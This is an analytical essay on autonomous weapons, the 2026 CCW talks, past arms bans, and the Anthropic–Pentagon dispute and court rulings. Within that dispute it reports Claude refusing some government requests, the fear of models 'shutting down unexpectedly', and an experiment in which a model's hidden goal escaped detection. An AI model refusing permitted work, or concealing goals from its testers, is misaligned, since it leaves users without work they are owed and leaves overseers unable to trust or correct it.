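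The danger is greatest with nuclear weapons. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that systems that could order a pre-emptive or retaliatory strike on their own would be "extraordinarily destabilizing". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits* reports that he thought every competitor had an interest in avoiding them. Work largely supports military AI and had ties to an AI contractor, so his support for this limit is more telling than a critic's.

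Escalation could change the game described earlier. Suppose the danger is so great that each state gets −1 if both build, while a state that holds back alone still gets 0. A state that is sure its rival will build then does better to hold back, contrary to the falling-behind argument. But a state that builds alone may still get 4, so each would have a reason to build first and hope that the other gave way.

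Senator Gallego argues in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. Leaders who expect fewer of their own soldiers to die may face less opposition at home. But this could also be true of piloted drones, and protecting soldiers is one of the best reasons to use either type of weapon.

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that a slow defence can also invite an attack, and that commanders can decide before a crisis what a machine may do. Both points are reasonable, but they make a stronger case for automatic missile defences than for weapons that search for targets near a tense border, where waiting a minute for a person's decision may do little harm. There is little evidence on either side, because major powers have not yet fought each other with such systems.

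### Weapons that weaker enemies can copy

A rich country that develops cheap autonomous weapons may help its poorer enemies. The United States has an advantage in expensive aircraft and highly trained crews. Autonomy reduces the value of that training, and software is easy to copy. Ukraine's developers retrained publicly available AI models on combat data, and operators needed just 30 minutes of training to use their drones. The Stimson Center, a US think tank, warned in 2022 that terrorists, criminals and warlords could acquire autonomous weapons.

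Restraint by one country might not prevent this, since Russia and Ukraine are already developing the technology and some of their engineers and equipment will go abroad after the war. Supporters of autonomous weapons therefore argue that the United States has to understand them to defend against them. The Pentagon already has a task force for countering drones. But a country can research defences without fielding machines that choose human targets, and a powerful country has good reason not to make such machines cheaper for everyone else.

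## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and earlier bans

A treaty could reduce the fear of falling behind by binding rivals at the same time. Governments have discussed one for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument", without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

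### One objection out of 128

Governments adopted the CCW in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols set the detailed rules for weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They last restricted a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the protocol on mines.

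A government that dislikes a new protocol has reasons to block it rather than simply stay out, even though a protocol binds only the states that ratify it. Allies and campaigners would judge every army by the new standard, and rules that enough states follow for long enough can become customary law, which can bind states that never signed. Türkiye guarded against this even when the experts' text was non-binding. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said for the record that accepting the wording did not mean recognising it as customary law.

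The previous attempt to open treaty negotiations failed at the review conference of December 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible. The United States had instead proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which attracted little support. Forty countries wanted new law at the time. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority.

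The talks have also been slow. From 2024 to 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts met for ten days a year. Ukraine, meanwhile, planned to put automated guidance in half its new drones within a year.

### What the experts agreed in September

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The report describes the weapons it covers, confirms that the law of war applies to them and sets out measures for keeping people in control.

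An earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), described a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Before the final version was adopted, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that this description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He said that soldiers who choose a particular enemy formation have selected the target themselves, but if they specify only a category, such as tanks, and the machine decides which ones to attack, the system is covered. A drone that can only follow a tank its pilot has marked therefore appears to fall outside the description, while one that can search an area for tanks falls inside it, even if its maker sells it for reconnaissance.

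The text would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with international humanitarian law, the law of war. That law requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions before attacking. A weapon that cannot meet these requirements is already unlawful, so the ban adds little. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly. ICRC (2026) proposed limiting the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, which would include a tank but not a civilian lorry carrying ammunition.

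Other autonomous weapons would be allowed under conditions that In den Bosch summarised at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Users would have to be able to understand a weapon's likely effects. States would have to reduce risks at various stages of the weapon's life and keep people responsible for its use. Armies would have to exercise "control and human judgment" to comply with the law.

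According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a draft from the start of the final week listed four components of control: a responsible chain of command; limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks; a rule that only a human could change those limits; and a way to deactivate the weapon. Under that draft, a commander could probably have sent drones to attack tanks in a defined area for an hour without approving each strike, but the drones could not have switched to trucks when they ran out of tanks.

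Negotiators weakened the text in the last days of the talks, largely at the insistence of Russia and the United States, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The last row of this table draws on France's account of what the adopted report still lacks.

| Subject | Draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Law that applies | international law generally | humanitarian law |
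| Design and development | mentioned | references removed |
| Predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable systems | mentioned | references removed |
| Ethical considerations | mentioned | reference removed |
| Changes to a weapon's mission limits | only by a human | no agreed restriction |

The last omission could matter most in combat, because a commander's limits on time and target do little to constrain a machine that can change them. The narrower legal scope matters more at home, where human rights law governs how police and soldiers treat protesters. But the CCW does not apply to riots and similar disturbances, so even a strong protocol would not stop a ruler from using autonomous weapons against a crowd.

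### Why some states want a treaty and others do not

In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted no, and China abstained. The vote showed how isolated the opponents were. But the General Assembly, which decides by majority, cannot force states to negotiate, so the vote did not weaken the opponents' position in Geneva.

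Before the review conference opened on 16 November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Austria had made the case for negotiations at the preparatory meeting in September. It argued that technology was advancing too fast for more general discussion, that differing national interpretations could undermine the law of war, and that another mandate only to hold discussions would not settle the remaining disputes.

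Russia told the same meeting that existing law applies in full and that it saw no convincing case for "preventive" restrictions. Its delegate said autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The claim about reducing harm has some merit, because machines do not panic or take revenge, but it does not justify letting each government set its own standard for control.

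In September, the United States asked for more time to work out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It did not reject a treaty, but it wanted more meetings, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. This weakens Russia's argument that existing law is enough, since the American delegation considered it unclear how that law applies. By November, the United States was proposing non-binding guidelines that would take five years to draft, according to NPR reporting cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

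Other governments' positions were less clear. India warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states "inhabit different security realities". China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Reports differ on France and Germany. NPR counted them among the countries seeking a strict timetable for binding rules, while The Guardian, as retold in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, counted them among those favouring a non-binding agreement. In September, France was open to negotiating but willing to accept less for the sake of consensus, which may explain the discrepancy.

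Russia held up the conference on its first day by objecting to how observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, would take part. No other state supported it, according to the German news agency DPA. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia obstructed the talks deliberately, while American officials looked for a compromise.

The delegates reached agreement shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Some delegates had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference instructed the experts to develop, or "elaborate", an instrument by consensus. The experts are to work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to A News. The timetable is much shorter than the one in the American plan, but the treaty's opponents can still block binding rules at the end.

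The conference also allowed little public scrutiny. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained that observers were shut out of many discussions. Citizens have to rely on diplomats' accounts to learn which government removed a safeguard and why.

Opponents of a treaty may have a tactical reason to keep producing limited agreements in Geneva. Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) suggests they may have shared the treaty supporters' interest in reaching consensus on the September text. If the CCW produced nothing, supporters would be more likely to take the issue to a forum where no state has a veto. Russia said in September that moving the issue elsewhere would be "counterproductive".

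### Blinding lasers: a narrow ban that held

In 1995 the members of the CCW adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had come to depend on them. A Chinese company was offering such a weapon for export that year, and the Pentagon had been developing its own. China, Russia and the United States all later joined the protocol, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since.

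States that gave up blinding lasers did not fall behind, mainly because they gave up so little. The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind, so armies could keep the ones that measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle temporarily. Blinding soldiers also had little advantage over shooting them, and the public found the idea repellent. The ban held without inspectors because states had little to gain from cheating.

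Autonomous weapons are a harder case because their advantages could be much greater. The September text also defines them by capability, while the laser protocol defines weapons by the designer's purpose. A definition based on purpose would be easier to evade, since a maker could describe a drone that hunts for targets as a surveillance aircraft. But a definition based on capability covers a wider range of useful equipment, which makes its rules harder to accept.

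### Biological weapons: a ban the Soviet Union broke in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection body. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

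The United States fell behind the Soviet Union in biological weapons after renouncing them in 1969. It gave them up partly because it already had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs that could spread to its own side. The Soviet Union never won a war through its lead or, as far as anyone knows, gained a major concession. The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

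This case is less reassuring about detection. The scientist defected more than 14 years after the treaty took effect, although American officials had suspected a violation after Sverdlovsk. That is longer than the ten years after which secret building became worthwhile in the simple game described earlier. Attempts to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft, saying it would not detect violations and could expose commercial and defence secrets. The convention is still in force with more than 180 members, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons.

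### Landmines: a ban that weakened near Russia

After CCW members failed to agree on a full ban on anti-personnel mines, Canada and other governments negotiated one outside the CCW. The treaty, signed in Ottawa in 1997, gained more than 160 members, which destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, then rose again as wars spread. The United States, Russia and China never joined, though for many years the United States did not export these mines and hardly used them.

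For a quarter of a century, most members of the Mine Ban Treaty lost little by belonging to it, because they did not expect an invasion. Russia's war in Ukraine made Russia's neighbours reconsider. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Their governments argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia used freely. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for this.

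It is unclear how much restraint had weakened these countries. Dense Russian minefields slowed Ukraine's offensive in 2023, but they also contained anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows. Anti-personnel mines make such fields harder to clear, so they account for only part of a minefield's effect. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay in the treaty.

Leaving the mine ban treaty takes six months, and a state at war when that period ends remains bound until the war is over. Russia's neighbours therefore had to decide whether to leave while they were still at peace. The same clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons would protect civilians when they most needed it, but it would also encourage governments that fear war to leave early or never join. Mines are quick to make, but a country that had stopped developing autonomous weapons might need longer to catch up, unless the treaty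 allowed research and banned only certain uses.

### Could anyone check the software?

Inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium, but they would need a drone's software to tell whether it is autonomous or piloted. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. Most governments would probably agree, because an enemy who studied the code might learn how to fool the weapon.

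A partial solution is to record a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from a program. Changing the program changes the fingerprint, so an inspector could check that a drone still carried an approved version without reading the code again. But someone would have to examine the program before approving it, and the owner could install a different one after the inspector left. The method would also miss drones the owner never declared.

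War provides a cruder check, because armies collect each other's wreckage. Suppose a share q of one side's drones carries forbidden software and the enemy recovers n of them at random in readable condition. The chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 5% of the drones break the rules, inspecting ten recovered drones gives a 40% chance of finding at least one violator, and inspecting a hundred gives a chance of more than 99%. Widespread cheating would be hard to hide in a long war between armies that use thousands of drones. The true chances would be lower, because many drones explode and the owner could encrypt or erase the software. Inspecting wreckage would also reveal cheating only in wartime, after the weapons had been used.

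A treaty could also require armies to keep secure records of who authorised each attack, what limits that person set and which version of the software was running. An investigator could compare these records with what happened. This would help most in countries whose courts or legislatures can demand the records. A government that wanted to cheat could forge them or refuse to hand them over.

Verification will therefore remain much weaker for autonomous weapons than for nuclear missiles. This matters most for a ban on software that gives a large military advantage, because a state would lose a lot if its rival cheated. Rules are safer to accept when violations leave visible evidence. For example, if a rule barred autonomous weapons from attacking people on foot, repeated strikes on infantry far beyond the reach of any radio link would at least raise suspicion.

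### A treaty without the main military powers

If the Geneva talks fail in 2028, supporters of a treaty could negotiate one through the UN General Assembly or among themselves, as states did for landmines and, in 2008, for cluster munitions. More than 95 states supported a treaty at the November conference, according to Stop Killer Robots, so one negotiated outside the CCW could have many members. But some supporters would be reluctant to leave the CCW. South Africa, which wants binding rules, warned in September that moving to another forum would deepen divisions.

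Such a treaty would not make the United States or Russia safer from the other, so it would not answer the argument about falling behind where that argument is strongest. It could still influence both countries through markets. Although the United States had never joined the ban on cluster bombs, Textron, their last American maker, announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them, citing weak orders and difficulty getting foreign sales approved. The effect was limited, though. When Ukraine ran short of shells in 2023, the United States sent it cluster munitions from its stockpile.

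This pressure would probably affect drones less. Their cameras, motors and processors have many civilian uses, and the largest military buyers would be outside the treaty. Members could refuse to buy or finance weapons that select human targets, but they could not easily stop a company in a non-member country from adding that function through a software update.

A smaller group of states could do more for their own citizens. They could require their armies to keep records, name a responsible commander and review a weapon again after its software changes. They could also close the gap in the CCW by applying the same rules to police and to soldiers at home. These duties would not depend on Russia's consent, and national courts could enforce them.

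Whether states near Russia can safely join the treaty will depend on how much it prohibits. If it covered automated final guidance, Russia's neighbours would probably refuse to join or would leave, as they left the landmine treaty. They would be more likely to accept a ban on autonomous attacks against people, because they would give up less military capability.

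## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a supplier refuses a use

No treaty yet limits autonomous weapons, but a company that supplies the software can set limits in its contracts. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tried to do this with the Pentagon. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon could do so.

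### The contract and its two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual rules for military customers, letting them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it continued to prohibit lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

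Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. It could not see what the military typed into Claude and could not alter or shut down a model already running on military systems. The Pentagon knew about the limits when it gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "all lawful uses" term, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general policy.

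Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential.

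Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". He had just described the company in a memo as an "unacceptable national security threat".

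### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet select and attack targets reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A developer has some authority on this point because it has seen how its models fail in testing.

Anthropic objected to mass surveillance on grounds of rights as well as reliability. Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible in ways that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold far more records about Americans than its staff could read, and a model could search and combine all of them. Anthropic also feared that Claude would collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

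Better models would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons where it rests on reliability, but they would strengthen the objection to mass surveillance by making such surveillance easier.

Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

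### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was about democratic accountability. Voters choose the President, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and told the company that its competitors had never raised such concerns.

As an example of how a veto might work, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If so, a commander in the middle of an operation might have needed an executive's permission.

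The Pentagon also argued that a model which refuses a task could make an operation fail. It pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

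The democratic argument is strong in principle, but the word "lawful" restricts the Pentagon less than it appears to. The main American limit on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own directive. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the January memo apparently removed the directive's requirement for human judgement. That may overstate the memo's effect, since Trump was still ordering an update to the directive in June. But the Pentagon's promise to obey the law offers a supplier little reassurance if the Pentagon can change the directive itself.

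The government's argument about failed operations changed during the lawsuit. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. After the company showed that it had no such access, the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before use, mainly by giving it realistic prompts. These tests may miss tampering, because in the experiment on hidden objectives described earlier, the team that could only question the model failed to find its secret goal. However, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so it had to show that Anthropic was less trustworthy than its competitors, and its evidence for that was mostly the dispute itself.

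### Why the two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets a company petition the D.C. Circuit in Washington within 60 days of being notified. Anthropic filed its case there on 9 March. The same day, it challenged the other designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, in federal district court in San Francisco.

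| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin, sitting alone | Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao; Karen Henderson dissented |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | no | yes |
| Did the government punish speech? | yes | no, it acted over a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | no | yes |
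| Result | designation unlawful | designation upheld |

The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that Congress meant covert acts such as planting malicious code, so the section does not cover a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. She found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would commit sabotage.

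Section 4713 is broader because it covers what "any person" may do and includes the words "otherwise manipulate". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's later petition, the majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and a company could be a risk without hostile intent if it builds restrictions into a model that the military relies on. Lin and the majority could therefore each be right about the definition in the law they were applying.

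The judges also viewed similar facts differently. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Lin found that the public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to the military operation.

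On free speech, Lin relied on timing and the officials' own words. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute had reached the press, and he acted the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons. Under the First Amendment, the government therefore had to show that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had kept quiet, and Lin held that it had not shown this. The Washington majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI.

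Lin was judging a wider set of actions, which may have made retaliation easier to see. Hegseth told contractors to end even their unrelated business with Anthropic, an order the government admitted had no basis in statute. A disagreement over a military contract does not explain that order, though it might explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude.

The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, since officials had shown no urgent need to skip those steps. The Pentagon's own regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. But the Washington majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. Anthropic says in its petition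 that the majority excused the missing steps because they would not have changed Hegseth's decision. If so, the reasoning is troubling, because an official who has already decided has the least reason to grant a hearing.

The courts may have differed most in how far they deferred to the military. In April the Washington judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them as weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in an active war. In September the majority said that the President and the defence secretary must balance the risks. Judges usually give officials less freedom over power stations than over military matters, and two weeks earlier, in the Campbell case, the same court had rejected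 the Energy Department's broad reading of "emergency".

Party loyalty only partly explains the split. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but a Republican president also appointed Henderson, who dissented. The Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. This must be a mistake, since that was the majority's view.

Lin's ruling removed the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but the surviving designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's complaint that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek,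 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but that is a small number on which to base a forecast.

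### Rivals took the work

Human Rights Watch reports that the Pentagon swiftly signed a deal with another supplier, OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use". Amodei told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI claimed to have negotiated were "safety theater", but he was criticising a competitor on the day his company lost the Pentagon's business.

One firm's refusal can deny the military a capability only if every other capable supplier refuses too. If five suppliers were each 80% likely to refuse, and decided independently, the chance that all of them would refuse is only about 33% (0.8⁵). The decisions are not independent, however, because each company can see what happened to the last one that refused. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude even in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing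 to do with weapons.

A supplier has more influence when customers cannot easily replace its product. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity. Within days, White House officials were discussing "opportunities for collaboration" on it. According to press reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency began using Mythos only weeks after the Pentagon, its parent department, had designated Anthropic a security risk.

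That influence is also limited. A single firm may lose the contract if its model is easy to replace. The harder the model is to replace, the more reason the government has to compel the firm to supply it, as Hegseth threatened to do. It is unclear whether a priority order under the Defense Production Act could remove the firm's terms of use.

Some OpenAI and Google employees wanted similar limits and filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. They could restrain their employers if enough of them refused to work on a project, but OpenAI had already signed a deal with the Pentagon.

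The episode is weak evidence about whether the United States would fall behind if it limited its own autonomous weapons, because Anthropic gave up business but the country kept its access to advanced AI. Only a rule that bound every supplier would test how national restraint affects the country's position.

### Holding each side to account

Voters cannot remove Anthropic's executives, and no public body approved the company's two limits. People who welcome these limits might object if another supplier barred the military from using its model to defend a particular ally. If the military came to depend on two or three developers, their contract terms could shape defence policy more than some laws do.

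Anthropic had much less power than that. It stated its limits in advance and offered to leave, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. Refusing to sell a product for a certain use is an ordinary commercial right. Deciding on exceptions during an operation would have been harder to defend, because it would have put a private company in the chain of command.

The government was also free to end its 2025 agreement with Anthropic, and Lin's ruling does not require it to buy anything from the company. Ending the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million. The company itself estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. The injunction prevented much of that damage, but the difference shows how far the government went beyond changing suppliers. Few companies could risk a penalty that large, so the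 measures could discourage others, including those that don't sell weapons, from criticising military policy.

Lin suspended the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, faster than the courts acted over the Campbell plant. The lawsuit made the emails and Michael's memo public, so outsiders could compare the official reasons with what officials were writing at the time.

Section 3252 requires the defence secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters without that explanation, and Congress did not ask for more information.

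Congress could also settle the underlying dispute by passing laws on AI surveillance of Americans and on human control of weapons. Suppliers would then have less reason to write their own limits, and every competitor would have to follow the same rules. The Senate committee's proposal to require human judgement by law would cover part of this. A supplier that agreed to "all lawful uses" would then know that the Pentagon could not remove the requirement by itself.
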